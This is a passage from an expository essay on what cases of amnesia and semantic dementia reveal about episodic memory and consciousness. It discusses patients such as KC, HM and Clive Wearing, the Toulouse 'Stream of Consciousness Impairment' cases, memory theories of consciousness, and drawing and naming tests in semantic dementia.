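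KC had as much trouble describing his future as his past. Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014), in *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time*, recount an interview in which Tulving asked KC what he would be doing the next day. After 15 seconds KC said he didn't know. He still remembered the question, and when Tulving asked him to describe his state of mind, he said it was blank. He compared it to being in an empty room while someone told him to go and find a chair.

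KC's answer is a report of an experience, though it is sometimes treated as a sign of missing consciousness. He tried to imagine tomorrow, noticed that nothing came, and found an apt comparison for what that was like. A person who was not conscious could not have had the experience he seems to be describing.

### Imagined scenes and wandering thoughts

KC's difficulty extended beyond his own past and future. Gao and colleagues note that he also could not retell in detail fairy tales and Bible stories he had known well. Retelling these stories does not require mental travel through one's own life, so the underlying problem may be with putting details together into a scene or a narrative.

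Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007), in *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, asked five patients with damage to both hippocampi and ten healthy people to imagine and describe ten situations. Most were ordinary scenes with no particular date, such as lying on a tropical beach or sitting in the main hall of a museum. A few concerned the person's own future. The researchers counted the details in each description, rated its quality, and asked participants how strongly they felt they were in the scene. They combined these measures into a score from 0 to 60.

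Participants also chose statements from a list to indicate whether they had imagined a continuous space or separate images, which gave a spatial coherence score from −6 to +6. Four of the five patients imagined much poorer scenes than the healthy participants did, and their scenes tended to be fragmentary. The fifth performed normally, perhaps because some of his hippocampal tissue still worked. Forgetting the task cannot easily explain the result, because the patients had a written reminder in front of them.

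Researchers disagree about whether the hippocampus is essential for imagining. Squire, van der Horst and colleagues (2010), in *Role of the hippocampus in remembering the past and imagining the future*, found that patients with hippocampal damage could imagine future events about as well as healthy people. These patients may have differed from amnesic patients who imagine poorly in how much damage they had outside the hippocampus, or in how much of the hippocampus still functioned. At least some people with this kind of amnesia clearly do imagine less well, but it is less certain that hippocampal damage alone always causes this.

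Asking patients to imagine a beach may not reveal much about what they think about when they have no task. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2018), in *Mind-Wandering in People with Hippocampal Damage*, accompanied six patients and twelve healthy people for two days. In 20 quiet moments, they asked each person what had been on their mind just before the question. This method suits people with amnesia because they need to remember only the last few seconds.

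The patients' minds wandered as often as the healthy people's. But the healthy people thought about the past, present and future, often in vivid visual scenes, whereas the patients thought mainly about the present, and their thoughts were mostly verbal and factual. For example, a healthy person looking out of a window might picture last summer's holiday, while a patient might think that it is raining and that rain is good for gardens.

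This is some of the best evidence that amnesia changes ordinary experience and not just performance on memory tests. It is also good evidence against the idea that consciousness fades when episodic memory is lost, since the patients had as much spontaneous thought as other people and could say what it was about. The sample was only six patients, though, all of them men.

### Are people with amnesia stuck in time?

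Scientists and writers have often described people with amnesia as trapped in the present. Suzanne Corkin, who studied HM for decades, called her book about him *Permanent Present Tense*. Others have argued that such patients lack "temporal consciousness". Craver and colleagues think this phrase can confuse readers. If it means only the ability to relive past events and imagine future ones, KC lacked it by definition. But readers easily take it to mean any awareness of having a past and a future, which KC did have.

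KC understood that time moves on, that past events stay in the past, and that what he did now could affect the future but not the past. When researchers gave him 15 events from his own life to place on a timeline, he put ten in the right order. Four of his five mistakes involved events he did not know about. But he placed events too close to one another and to the present, and he usually thought he was about ten years younger than he was.

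KC's answers to a questionnaire about attitudes to time suggest that he cared about the future as well as knowing about it. He scored in the first percentile for living for the pleasure of the moment, and his highest scores were for thinking positively about the past and for orientation towards the future. But these are self-reports, and someone can agree with sensible statements about planning without making any plans, so his choices are better evidence.

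Craver and colleagues describe a test of delay discounting, in which people choose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later. Someone who prefers $50 today to $100 next year is discounting the future money by at least half. Over delays of up to ten years, KC's choices were within the range of those of 18 healthy people, and like them, he was more patient when the sums were large. If he had been stuck in the present, he should have discounted future money very steeply, and if time had meant nothing to him, he should always have chosen the larger sum.

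In another experiment, which tested choices about risk, KC preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Most people make the same two choices, but the choices are inconsistent because the second pair of options is the first with both probabilities divided by four. One explanation is that people take the certain $3,000 because they anticipate how much they would regret gambling and getting nothing.

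Craver and colleagues suggest that KC may have been sensitive to future regret too. This is the weakest part of their case. KC could explain what regret is, but he could not think of anything that he or anyone he knew regretted. Gao and colleagues point out that the result might instead mean that anticipated regret does not drive this choice in healthy people. They also acknowledge that KC may have reached his normal decisions about delayed rewards in an abnormal way.

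Even so, KC understood the future and took it into account. He could think about next year if a question required it, although he could not picture himself there. The claim that he was stuck in time is closer to the truth if it describes where such patients' thoughts go when left alone, as McCormick and colleagues found.

*The history of episodic memory* explains that Tulving came to use "autonoesis" to stress awareness of the self and "chronesthesia" to stress awareness of subjective time, though he regarded them as closely linked. The phrase "stuck in time" does not distinguish between the two. KC's case suggests that awareness of time should be divided further, since a person can locate his life in time without being able to relive any of it.

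### Feelings that outlast the memory of their cause

HM's satisfaction at winning the car game may have lasted longer than his memory of it, but nobody measured his mood. Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010), in *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, measured mood in five patients with severe amnesia after hippocampal damage. They asked the patients how they felt before a series of sad film clips, straight afterwards and again later. In between, they tested what the patients remembered. A second experiment used happy films.

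The patients remembered far less about the films than healthy people did, and one could not recall any details. Yet they stayed sad after the sad films and happy after the happy ones, well after they had forgotten what they saw. Some of them may not have known why they felt that way.

The patients' sad expressions and reports of sadness more likely reflected what they felt than what they thought the researchers expected. A patient who has forgotten a sad film has also forgotten the most obvious reason to think she ought to be sad.

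The experiment shows that a feeling can continue without any recollection of the event that caused it, but not that it can continue without any kind of memory. The films must have left some change in the brain or body, and a defender of a memory theory could call the lingering mood a form of emotional memory. But the defender would then be giving up the claim that the feeling depended on *episodic* memory, and would be using "memory" to cover any effect of the past on the present, including a bruise.

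### People who never developed normal episodic memory

HM and KC had normal memories until they were adults, so one could object that the abilities they kept had developed through years of remembering. Studying people with developmental amnesia, whose hippocampi were damaged at birth or in childhood, can test this objection.

*Differential effects of early hippocampal pathology on episodic and semantic memory* (Vargha-Khadem, Gadian and colleagues, 1997) described three such people, one injured at birth, one at about four and one at nine. As teenagers or young adults, they could not reliably find their way around, keep appointments or say what they had done that day. But they had attended ordinary schools, spoke and read competently, and knew a normal or nearly normal amount about the world. Tulving and Markowitsch (1998) thought the memory impairment was unsurprising after such damage, but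 called the intellectual development unexpected.

The person injured at birth is the most important of the three because she had never had a period of normal episodic memory. She still became a teenager who could talk about what she thought and felt, and lasting benefits from earlier years of normal remembering cannot explain that ability.

These cases do not fully answer the objection, because the damage was partial. Jon, the best known of the three, has hippocampi about half the normal size and can recall at least a few events from his life. Craver and colleagues found normal attitudes to time and normal patience about money in a group of patients that included HC, another person with early damage. Two teams tested whether she could imagine future events in normal detail and reached opposite conclusions. People with developmental amnesia have never remembered normally but retain some of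 the hippocampus, and KC, who had almost none, had once remembered normally. No well-studied patient has lacked episodic memory entirely from the start.

Tulving and others have argued that autonoetic awareness does not develop until the age of about four. If this is right, healthy three-year-olds lack it, but hardly anyone would conclude that they feel no pain.

### Which kind of consciousness is lost

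KC lost both episodic memory and autonoetic awareness, but the two may not be so closely tied that the first loss caused the second. Schwartz and Cleary mention a person with a brain injury who could recollect events but did not feel that the memories were his own. De Brigard argues in *Episodic memory without autonoetic consciousness* that autonoetic consciousness is not a valid scientific construct, and that episodic memory would not require it even if it were. Wheeler, Stuss and Tulving (1997), in *Toward a Theory of Episodic Memory*, connect autonoetic consciousness with the frontal lobes, which were intact in HM but not in KC.

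Whether KC lacked one thing or two does not affect the conclusion about consciousness. He could not relive his past or picture his future, but he could still see, think, make choices and describe his own mind. He lost a large class of experiences, and with them much of the detail of imagined scenes, but he was still conscious in the sense of having experiences. In adults, then, episodic memory is not necessary for consciousness, and its clearest role is to shape what people experience.

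Losing episodic memory may also affect how people experience the present. HM once said that his life was like waking from a dream, and the musician Clive Wearing wrote repeatedly in his diary that he had just woken for the first time. Both men were still describing experience, but each stretch of it seems to have felt disconnected from the one before.

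## Short-term continuity and memory theories of consciousness

HM could not remember a game he had just won, but he could follow a sentence to its end, which also requires memory. Someone listening to a melody has to retain the last few notes in some form, or she would hear only unrelated sounds. The philosopher Edmund Husserl held that the present, as we experience it, always spans some time. Postle applies this idea to amnesia and contrasts this extended present with a series of isolated instants. Consciousness might therefore require memory over seconds, even if it does not require memory over years.

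How much memory an experience needs depends on the length of time it spans. A stab of pain may need hardly any, hearing a melody needs a few seconds of it, and the sense of having been awake all morning needs much more. In a few people with amnesia, this last sense seems to have failed.

### Clive Wearing

In March 1985, herpes encephalitis left Clive Wearing, an English musician and musicologist in his mid-forties, unable to retain new events for more than a few seconds. He also lost nearly all his memories of his earlier life. *The Abyss*, by the neurologist Oliver Sacks (2007), describes the journal Wearing began to keep. At 2:10 one afternoon he wrote that he was properly awake, at 2:14 that he was finally awake, and at 2:35 that he was completely awake. He crossed out or contradicted his earlier claims, and soon filled hundreds of almost identical pages. Postle reports that Wearing made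 an entry every 5 to 45 minutes when he was alone.

Wearing told his wife, Deborah, that he had not heard, seen, touched or smelled anything until that moment, and that it was like being dead. She thought he believed he had only just become conscious because he could find no memory of having been awake earlier.

Yet he could still do things that take several seconds of continuous attention, such as sight-reading, singing, playing the organ with his hands and feet, and conducting his old choir. When Sacks visited him in 2005, Wearing brought up the number of orders in which eight bells can ring. He multiplied eight by seven by six and so on down to one, and said the answer was forty thousand (it is 40,320). Deborah Wearing wrote that the momentum of a piece of music carried him from bar to bar, and that he was lost again when it stopped. He evidently still had the short-term memory that music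 requires.

An episode from early in his illness seems to be evidence against this. His wife, Deborah Wearing, found him holding a chocolate in one palm and repeatedly covering it with his other hand. He could feel that it had not moved, but whenever he uncovered it he insisted that it was a new one. He also said, however, that the chocolate had changed and had not been like that before, which suggests that he retained something from his last look and that his visual experience was not starting completely afresh every couple of seconds. His wife compared his life to a film with bad continuity, in which a half-empty glass is suddenly full, but this was her attempt to imagine his experience, not his own description.

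Wearing's amnesia was also unusually complicated. The memory researcher Larry Squire told Sacks that damage limited to the medial temporal lobe would produce an impairment like HM's, and that Wearing's might also involve the frontal lobes, the outer temporal lobes or the base of the forebrain. Wearing's general knowledge had suffered too, and when Sacks asked him to name all the composers he knew, he named six. He also took heavy tranquillisers for years. It is therefore risky to attribute everything he said about waking to the loss of episodic memory.

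### Three patients in Toulouse

Wearing's experience does not seem to have been unique. *Subjective experience of ‘Stream of Consciousness Impairment’ in three patients* (Servais, Gérard and colleagues, 2026) describes two men and a woman who also repeatedly felt that they had just woken. All three had autoimmune encephalitis, in which the immune system attacks the brain, and scans showed abnormal signal in the hippocampus and amygdala on both sides.

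| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 50, man | 45, man | 54, woman |
| Antibody | Anti-AK5 | Anti-Hu | Anti-GAD |
| Days from diagnosis to testing | 116 | 20 | 67 |
| General cognitive screening | 21 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Questions about the date and time | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Drawing a complex figure from memory | −4.49 | −4.49 | −4.49 |
| Recognising pictures | −23.5 and −25.5 | 8 of 10 on a simpler test | −19.3 |

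The negative numbers are z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a score is from the average of healthy people. Servais and colleagues counted scores below −1.65 as impaired, so most of these scores are extremely low. Patient 2 could still recognise pictures fairly well, although he forgot events within seconds or minutes. Patient 1 could not give his address or his sons' ages, and patient 3 scored far below normal when asked about events from any period of her life. The general screening scores are also poor, but more than half of the points each patient lost were on questions about time and place.

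Patient 1 said he had just realised he was in the room, without being aware that he had been there before, and that everything he perceived felt new. Patient 2 said, "I have the impression that I just woke up from a three-minute nap". Patient 3 said she felt she was "re-existing" and had not seen or heard from herself in a very long time. The two men found the experience peculiar, but patient 3, like Wearing, did not seem to question it.

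Servais and colleagues call the phenomenon "Stream of Consciousness Impairment", after William James's description of consciousness as a stream without breaks. They propose four criteria:

1. The person has a sudden, spontaneous and brief feeling of waking up, without having been asleep.
2. These episodes recur.
3. The person has lost memories of their own past.
4. The person has very severe anterograde amnesia without general intellectual decline.

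The criteria are provisional. The researchers do not yet know what triggers the episodes, so they cannot suggest questions that would reveal them. They also cannot say how severe the amnesia has to be.

In their view, the disorder impairs the continuity of consciousness but not consciousness itself. The claim that the patients remained conscious is very well supported. They were awake and responsive, spoke well, and could describe what they were experiencing, and a man who notices that a room feels new to him must be experiencing the room. It is less certain that the continuity of their consciousness was impaired. The patients spoke in connected sentences, so each stretch of their experience presumably had some continuity within it. The break was between one stretch and the one before, and it may have been only in the patients' sense of how the two were connected.

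### Why most people with amnesia do not report waking

If forgetting the last few minutes were enough to make people feel they had just woken, most people with severe amnesia would feel this way. Postle describes a near-continual experience of having just woken as an essential quality of amnesia from medial temporal damage, but his examples are HM and Wearing.

Servais and colleagues doubt that HM had the same experience as their patients. He often said that his state was like waking from a dream, but researchers who knew him described this as a stereotyped remark, and nobody recorded sudden episodes like those seen in Toulouse. He once explained the comparison by adding that he just didn't remember. He also said that he constantly worried about whether he had just done or said something wrong. Someone who cannot remember the last few minutes could understandably have this worry without feeling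 that they had been unconscious.

The experience is not typical of other memory disorders either. People with Korsakoff's syndrome or Alzheimer's disease do not usually report it, although those with Korsakoff's are often as disoriented as the Toulouse patients. Transient global amnesia is a sudden and severe memory loss that normally clears up within a day. People who have it keep asking where they are, but Servais and colleagues know of none who said they had just woken.

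Servais and colleagues hypothesize that the speed of the damage may explain the difference from Alzheimer's disease, because a brain that loses its hippocampus gradually has time to adapt. But transient global amnesia also begins suddenly, as did HM's amnesia. Their second hypothesis is that the damage or disruption has to extend beyond the hippocampus to a wider network that includes the thalamus, but Korsakoff's syndrome also affects that network. Neither sudden onset nor damage to the thalamus seems to be enough by itself, and three patients are too few to show which combination would be. Servais and colleagues add that the experience may be more common than it seems because nobody has looked for it.

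Korsakoff's syndrome may also differ because patients often confabulate, producing false memories without intending to deceive. Sacks describes a profoundly amnesic man who, within a few minutes, took him for a friend, a customer in his delicatessen, a kosher butcher and another doctor, and noticed nothing wrong. Someone whose brain supplies a false account of the last ten minutes may have no gap to notice. This is speculative, but researchers could test it by comparing amnesic patients who confabulate with those who do not.

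### A feeling or an inference?

A patient who says he has just woken may be describing how the moment feels, or he may be inferring it from having no earlier memories. Deborah Wearing gives the second explanation for her husband's statements. It fits many of them, because he often made claims about the past. For example, he said he had been without sight or sound for years, which he could not have remembered.

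However, people with amnesia need not conclude that they have only just woken up. Sacks points out that an amnesic person who sees an empty coffee cup, or his own handwriting in a diary, can work out that he has been doing things. Most people with amnesia make plausible guesses like this. Wearing had a journal full of his own handwriting and still repeatedly concluded that he had only just woken up. This suggests that something about the present moment made the conclusion compelling, although damage to his frontal lobes could also have impaired his judgement.

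The two men in Toulouse found their impression of having been asleep odd, which makes them better evidence that it was a feeling rather than an inference. A person who had only inferred that he had been asleep could drop the idea when he saw that it made no sense. Their impression seems to have been more like a visual illusion, such as a straight stick that looks bent in water even to someone who knows it is straight.

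The timing is harder to explain. The patients' memories were missing all day, but the feeling came and went, so missing memories cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps the patients only sometimes noticed the loss. Servais and colleagues observed the episodes during clinical interviews, and an interviewer's questions about the time or place could easily have made the patients notice it.

A feeling and an inference could also be two parts of one process. Failing to recall something can cause a feeling, as when a word is on the tip of one's tongue. A patient might turn his attention to the last few minutes, find nothing there, and then feel that the present is a beginning. This would account for the suddenness and the puzzlement, but nobody has tested it. One could ask patients at random moments what they are experiencing, without mentioning the past, much as McCormick and colleagues did in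 their study of mind-wandering. If patients still reported the feeling, questions about the past would be less likely to have caused it.

HM's judgement of time suggests that experience over short periods can remain intact. In an experiment by Whitman Richards, described by Postle, HM reproduced intervals of less than 20 seconds normally but made large errors on longer ones. Richards estimated by extrapolation that an hour would seem like three minutes to HM, and a year like three hours. Postle suggests from this that HM's lived present may have been a "knife-edge". But the results for short intervals suggest that it was longer than that, since 20 seconds is enough for a sentence or a phrase of music. The figure for a year is also a very long extrapolation. Nobody yet knows whether the Toulouse patients would perform like HM, because Servais and colleagues did not systematically test their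 sense of duration.

### What amnesic patients keep for a few seconds

Most patients with amnesia can hold a small amount of information in mind as long as nothing distracts them. Postle describes a woman who had lost cells in both hippocampi but whose cortex showed no disease at autopsy. She could repeat six digits in order and five in reverse, do mental arithmetic, and work out when the hidden rule of a card-sorting game had changed. She lost only two points on a 30-point screening test, both for failing to recall something from earlier in the test. But she could recall very little of a 16-word list several minutes after the examiner read it to her.

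Much of working memory survives in ordinary amnesia, so amnesia cannot show whether consciousness requires it. KF, who could recall only the first of two spoken digits after a head injury, is a better test. His case suggests that consciousness does not require a normal memory span for speech, but he had not lost every kind of short-term memory. To rule out any need for memory lasting seconds, researchers would have to find a conscious person who had none at all, and it is hard to imagine how such a person could understand a question about whether they were conscious.

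Working memory is not completely spared in amnesia, however. On one theory, the hippocampus represents relations between things, for example that a key is to the left of a cup. Postle reports that patients with hippocampal damage do poorly on tests of where objects were relative to one another, even after a one-second delay. In another study, three patients with medial temporal damage had trouble recognising single faces, colours and locations after four seconds. Because there were so few patients and their damage varied, Postle advises against drawing strong conclusions from the study.

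Perception may suffer as well. According to Budson and colleagues, typically people with hippocampal damage lose the ability to perceive subtle differences between scenes, and people with damage to the neighbouring perirhinal cortex lose the same ability for faces. Perception and memory are hard to separate here, because a person comparing two similar photographs usually has to look from one to the other and remember the first while looking at the second.

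If these findings are right, hippocampal damage affects experience from one second to the next as well as memories of last week. A patient might see a kitchen well but lose track of how the things on the table were arranged as soon as he looks away. That would be a change in the contents of his consciousness, but it gives no reason to doubt that he sees the kitchen.

### The memory theory step by step

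The memory theory of Budson and colleagues starts with a timing problem. A professional baseball player has about an eighth of a second after the pitcher releases the ball to decide whether to swing. But in experiments that Benjamin Libet and colleagues published in 1979, people did not experience a stimulus until about half a second after it began. If that delay is typical, batters decide whether to swing before they consciously see the ball coming.

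Later events can also change how people experience earlier ones. If a red disk appears on a screen for 40 milliseconds, people see it as red, but if a green disk then replaces it for the same length of time, they see a single yellow disk. The brain seems to determine what people see only after both disks have appeared.

Budson and colleagues propose that unconscious processes perceive, decide and act, and that conscious experience is remembering what those processes did. On their account, the remembering can come late because it is not needed to guide the action. People don't notice the delay because the brain assigns the memory to the time of the original event. The brain can also revise the memory before it becomes conscious, which is how people can experience two disks as one.

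Episodic memory records the past poorly, because people forget a great deal and misremember much of the rest. But it is good at recombining pieces of the past to imagine what might happen next. Budson and colleagues argue that consciousness first evolved as part of this memory system, and that problem-solving, abstract thought and language later came to use it.

Finally, they widen the theory from episodic memory to a single "conscious memory system" that also includes sensory, working and semantic memory. They suggest that each region of the cerebral cortex can support its own kind of awareness independently of the others. They do not claim to explain why this processing should feel like something.

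According to the theory, the brain processes many things at once, but experience seems to flow because the memory system bundles events and puts them in order. Servais and colleagues apply this idea to their patients. If the brain fails to connect one moment with the next, each new moment may feel like a beginning.

Budson, Hinze Hogendoorn and Donna Rose Addis published an updated version of the theory in 2026. As Boston University summarises it, unconscious perception maintains a timeline of the recent past, the present and the near future. The brain keeps editing this timeline as its best estimate, and people consciously remember it. In this account, remembering, perceiving and imagining depend on the same processes of simulation, and there is no sharp boundary between perception and memory over periods from milliseconds to seconds.

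### Does amnesia refute the memory theory?

Budson and colleagues accept that hippocampal damage does not appear to disrupt consciousness in the ordinary sense, but they argue that it impairs some important aspects of consciousness, including the ability to imagine the future and update one's sense of self. They speculate that someone born with no working hippocampus would not have normal consciousness. Nobody has been able to check this, because the well-studied people with developmental amnesia all have some hippocampus left.

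Their wider definition of memory does account for the amnesic cases. HM lost most of one part of the conscious memory system and kept the others, so the theory predicts that he would be conscious. His case is also compatible with the evolutionary claim, because a trait that evolved for one function can later be used without serving it. Feathers, for example, may have evolved to keep animals warm before they were used for flight.

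People with amnesia lack memories of events from minutes or years ago, but they keep the memory, covering about half a second, that is supposed to make up their experience of the present. If losing the first kind of memory is weak evidence about the second, then other evidence about the first kind also supports the theory less than it seemed to. For example, the finding that people use episodic memory to imagine the future does not show that they use it to see a red disk.

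It is also debatable whether the half-second process should count as memory. If a television broadcast reaches viewers a few seconds late, we would still say that they are watching the match, not remembering it. Similarly, the delay before an experience might just be the time the brain takes to produce it. The yellow disk has a similar explanation, in which the second colour alters the processing of the first before the person experiences either. Budson and colleagues discuss such an explanation for a related illusion, in which a dot seems to move and change colour, and they regard the explanation as compatible with their theory. But if ordinary sensory processing explains the illusion, it is unclear what the idea of remembering adds.

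It is also hard to know what evidence would count against the theory. Budson and colleagues suggest looking for explicit memory without awareness, or awareness without any kind of explicit memory. These would be good tests if researchers could identify explicit memory without first deciding whether the person was aware of it. Budson and colleagues' treatment of two experiments shows how hard that is.

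In the first experiment, participants saw pairs of stimuli so briefly, and so well hidden by other images, that they were apparently unaware of them. When they later made inferences that depended on these stimuli, some answered faster, but their accuracy was no better than chance. Brain scans showed activity in areas associated with episodic memory. Budson and colleagues reply that the participants may have been slightly aware of the stimuli, or that they formed no true episodic memory.

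In the second experiment, people guessed after a delay where a target had appeared, and did better than chance even when they said they had not seen it. Recordings suggested that the brain retained seen and unseen targets in different ways. Budson and colleagues accept the result but question whether retaining unseen targets should be called working memory.

Both replies are reasonable. Accuracy did not improve in the first experiment, and many things that change behaviour are not working memory. But if a process counts as working or episodic memory only when it is conscious, nobody could find an unconscious example. Finding an experience without memory would be similarly difficult, because almost any experience will involve some brief storage of sensory information, which the theory counts as memory. Budson and colleagues admit that the experiments are a problem for them, and say that many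 of their hypotheses may be wrong.

The theory would be easier to test if its supporters defined each kind of memory by what it does, such as how long it lasts and what information it retains. Madan (2023), in *Memory and Consciousness*, takes roughly this approach to episodic memory, and would count a memory as episodic if it records what happened, where and when, whether or not anyone consciously relives it.

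Madan makes three claims, of which the first two are uncontroversial. People usually retrieve episodic memories consciously, and people such as HM and Wearing can be conscious without forming new ones. The third is that an episodic memory can be retrieved without consciousness. This claim depends largely on Madan's definition of episodic memory, which allows an animal or a person to retrieve the details of an event without consciously reliving it. Madan also suggests that unconscious episodic memory might explain how a single experience can affect later decisions. Neither the definition nor this suggestion proves that such unconscious memories exist, and someone who accepts Tulving's definition would deny that they were episodic. Still, both sides could measure memory as Madan defines it, which they can't do with the broader notion of a conscious memory system.

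Dafni-Merom and Arzy (2023), in *Consciousness, Memory, and the Human Self*, suggest adding the self, and how people represent it through time, to the theory. This might help explain how patient 3 in Toulouse, who felt that she had not seen *herself* for ages, experienced herself over time, but it would not explain why she had any experience at all.

### Consciousness in the hippocampus

Two other theories tie consciousness much more closely to the hippocampus, and amnesia tests them more directly. A. J. McComas, whose 2022 book Servais and colleagues cite, regards the hippocampus as necessary for consciousness because its activity produces the constantly changing sequence of short-term memories that makes up consciousness. Servais and colleagues think the theory fits their patients, because a damaged hippocampus might fail to connect each moment to the one before. The theory fits less well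 with amnesic patients' ability to repeat digits, do sums and follow a conversation. These abilities all need short-term memory, most of which seems to survive severe hippocampal damage.

Behrendt (2013), in *Conscious Experience and Episodic Memory*, proposes a more specific mechanism. Cells in CA3, a part of the hippocampus, are densely connected to one another. Several times a second, in step with the brain's theta rhythm, they settle into a new pattern that combines objects with their place, time and emotional significance. On this theory, each pattern is a new memory of an event and its content is what the person experiences at that moment, so seeing a dog in the park consists of forming a memory of it.

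Behrendt anticipates the objection that people with severe amnesia are conscious, and replies that consciousness requires the brain to form event memories, but the brain need not keep them. Similarly, people have dreams but forget most of them. Behrendt adds that the surgeon did not remove all of HM's hippocampus. The part that remained may have worked. Postle reports that one kind of scan detected no blood flow in HM's medial temporal lobes, but that another found activity in the surviving tissue when HM looked at new pictures, much as in healthy people.

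Because forming a memory is different from keeping it, rapid forgetting alone cannot refute the theory. But if the hippocampus produces all conscious experience, destroying most of it should do more than make memories shorter-lived. KC had lost most of both hippocampi, yet he could describe the blankness he found when he tried to imagine the next day. Defenders of the theory could say that the remaining tissue was enough, but they would then need to specify how much is enough and which parts of experience should fade as tissue is lost.

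Behrendt also replies, more radically, that a person without consciousness might not behave very differently from anyone else. If so, KC's conversation would not show that he was conscious. But Behrendt uses dreams, mental images and hallucinations to link consciousness to the hippocampus, and we know about these in other people mainly because they describe them. If KC's description of his own mind is not good evidence, it is hard to see why their descriptions should be.

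## Semantic dementia and the loss of conceptual knowledge

Semantic dementia is roughly the reverse of the amnesia of HM and KC, who lost their memory for events but kept most of what they knew about the world. Early in the disease, patients can usually say what they did last week and speak in fluent, grammatical sentences, but they gradually stop knowing what things are. Anand, Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations*, note that when a doctor asks about a patient's comprehension, the patient may ask what comprehension is.

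### Losing the concept as well as the word

People with semantic dementia gradually lose the concepts behind words. The review *An update on semantic dementia* reports that patients can repeat a word such as "violin" or "caterpillar" without any idea what it means. A healthy person who momentarily can't think of the word "corkscrew" still has the concept, so she can pick a corkscrew out of a drawer and open a bottle with it.

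The best evidence that patients are losing concepts comes from tests that need few words or none. Bozeat, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2000), in *Non-verbal semantic impairment in semantic dementia*, tested ten patients on recognising sounds and matching things by meaning. A patient who failed with an item in one form tended to fail with the same item in other forms. Luzzi, Snowden and colleagues (2007), in *Distinct patterns of olfactory impairment in Alzheimer's disease, semantic dementia, frontotemporal dementia*, found a similar loss with smells. Patients with semantic dementia could tell smells apart normally but were severely impaired at identifying them.

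In *Flavour processing in semantic dementia*, Piwnica-Worms, Omar and colleagues (2010) had three patients and six healthy people eat jelly beans in pairs. Participants said whether the two flavours were the same and whether they usually go together, as chocolate and coffee do in Britain. They also chose which of three labelled pictures matched the second bean. The patients could tell the flavours apart as well as the healthy people did, but they did no better than chance at saying which combinations were usual. Two patients were also close to chance at identifying flavours, while the third, at an earlier stage, scored at the bottom of the healthy range.

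The researchers also tested a man with another form of progressive aphasia, who was worse than everyone else at telling flavours apart but identified them about as well as the least affected patient. This suggests that identifying a flavour isn't simply harder than noticing a difference. In a separate test of which combinations were pleasant, the two patients with semantic dementia who completed it gave answers within the healthy range. They apparently still liked and disliked flavours much as other people do, even when they didn't know what they were tasting.

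### The main tests and typical scores

Many studies use the same 64 drawings of animals, birds, fruit, household items, tools and vehicles. In the naming test, the patient says what each drawing shows. In word-picture matching, the patient hears a word, such as "duck", and points to one of ten pictures from the same category, so the duck appears among other birds. In a third test, Pyramids and Palm Trees, the patient decides, for example, whether a pyramid goes better with a palm tree or a pine tree. Patients can take this test using only pictures.

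Patterson, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2006), in *"Presemantic" Cognition in Semantic Dementia*, report scores for 14 patients. The table shows the least impaired patient, one from the middle of the group and the most impaired. The averages for healthy people come from Bozeat, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2003), in *A duck with four legs*.

| Test (maximum score) | Healthy average | JP | DV | JG | Score from guessing |
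|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming drawings (64) | 62.3 | 49 | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Matching words to pictures (64) | 63.7 | 63 | 49 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Matching pictures by meaning (52) | 51.2 | 47 | 41 | 35 | 26 |
| Copying a complex figure (36) | 34 | 36 | 36 | 34 | – |
| Counting cubes in a drawing (10) | 9.7 | 10 | 10 | 9 | – |
| Digits repeated in order | 6.8 | 5 | 8 | 6 | – |

Naming declines first because it requires one exact word, whereas someone with only a vague idea of a duck may still be able to point to the right bird. JG could name almost nothing, and her word-picture matching was barely better than guessing. She got 35 of 52 items right, a score that someone guessing would match or beat only about once in a hundred attempts. So she probably still had some conceptual knowledge, and her case can't show what a person with none would be like.

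Patients with semantic dementia often manage well at home, sometimes using objects they can say little about. In *The Role of Conceptual Knowledge in Object Use*, Hodges, Bozeat and colleagues (2000) tested nine patients on 20 everyday objects to find out why. In *When objects lose their meaning*, a later study of eight patients, Bozeat, Lambon Ralph and colleagues found that the more patients knew about the objects, the better they could demonstrate their use. Moderately impaired patients did better when they also had the thing the object is used on, such as a nail for a hammer.

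These results seem to conflict with reports that the same patients used some of their own things normally. *The influence of personal familiarity and context on object use*, by the same team, examines whether the discrepancy can be explained by who owns the object and where the patient uses it. A man who has filled the same kettle every morning for ten years may rely on a habit tied to that kettle and kitchen, in which case he could make tea at home and still be baffled by a kettle in a clinic.

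### A duck with four legs

Delayed copying shows particularly clearly how concepts decay. Bozeat and colleagues gave the 64 drawings to three patients, DS, DC and IF, who had mild, moderate and severe semantic impairment. Each patient drew every item in three ways, on separate occasions:

1. In immediate copying, the picture stayed in view.
2. In delayed copying, the researcher took the picture away and the patient counted to 15, which takes about ten seconds, before drawing it.
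3. In drawing from name, the patient heard only the name, and a hint if necessary. The hint for the duck said that it swims on ponds and lays eggs, but not what it looks like.

The researchers scored each drawing by its features, so artistic skill mattered little. They looked for the features that all four healthy people had drawn. A duck without a beak counted as an omission, and a duck with four legs as an intrusion.

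The patients copied well while they could see the picture. When they drew it after a ten-second delay, they left out more features and added more wrong ones. When they drew from the name alone, they left out still more features but added about as many wrong ones as after the delay. The differences between the three tasks were largest in IF, the most impaired patient.

The researchers called a feature distinctive if it appeared in healthy people's drawings of fewer than half the items in a category, and shared otherwise. Wings, for example, would be shared if healthy people drew them on six of eight birds. Patients most often left out distinctive features and rarely left out features common to nearly all animals. The features they wrongly added were mostly shared ones, such as an extra pair of legs.

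To test whether poor memory for what the patients had just seen could explain the omissions, Bozeat and colleagues repeated the test with abstract shapes, which have almost no meaning. All three patients scored within the range of the healthy people, though on the most complicated shapes they averaged 16.7 points against 22. Weak visual memory may therefore have contributed a little, but someone who had only forgotten part of a picture would be unlikely to draw a duck with four legs. The patient who did this seems to have filled in the drawing from what was left of her knowledge of animals in general.

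Intrusions, or features added by mistake, were more common in drawings of animals than of manufactured objects. Animals resemble one another more than tools and vehicles do, so there are more common features to add. The difference disappeared once the researchers took into account how widely each feature was shared, so it does not show that the disease affects the two kinds of knowledge differently. Manufactured objects usually lost their details and came to look like boxes.

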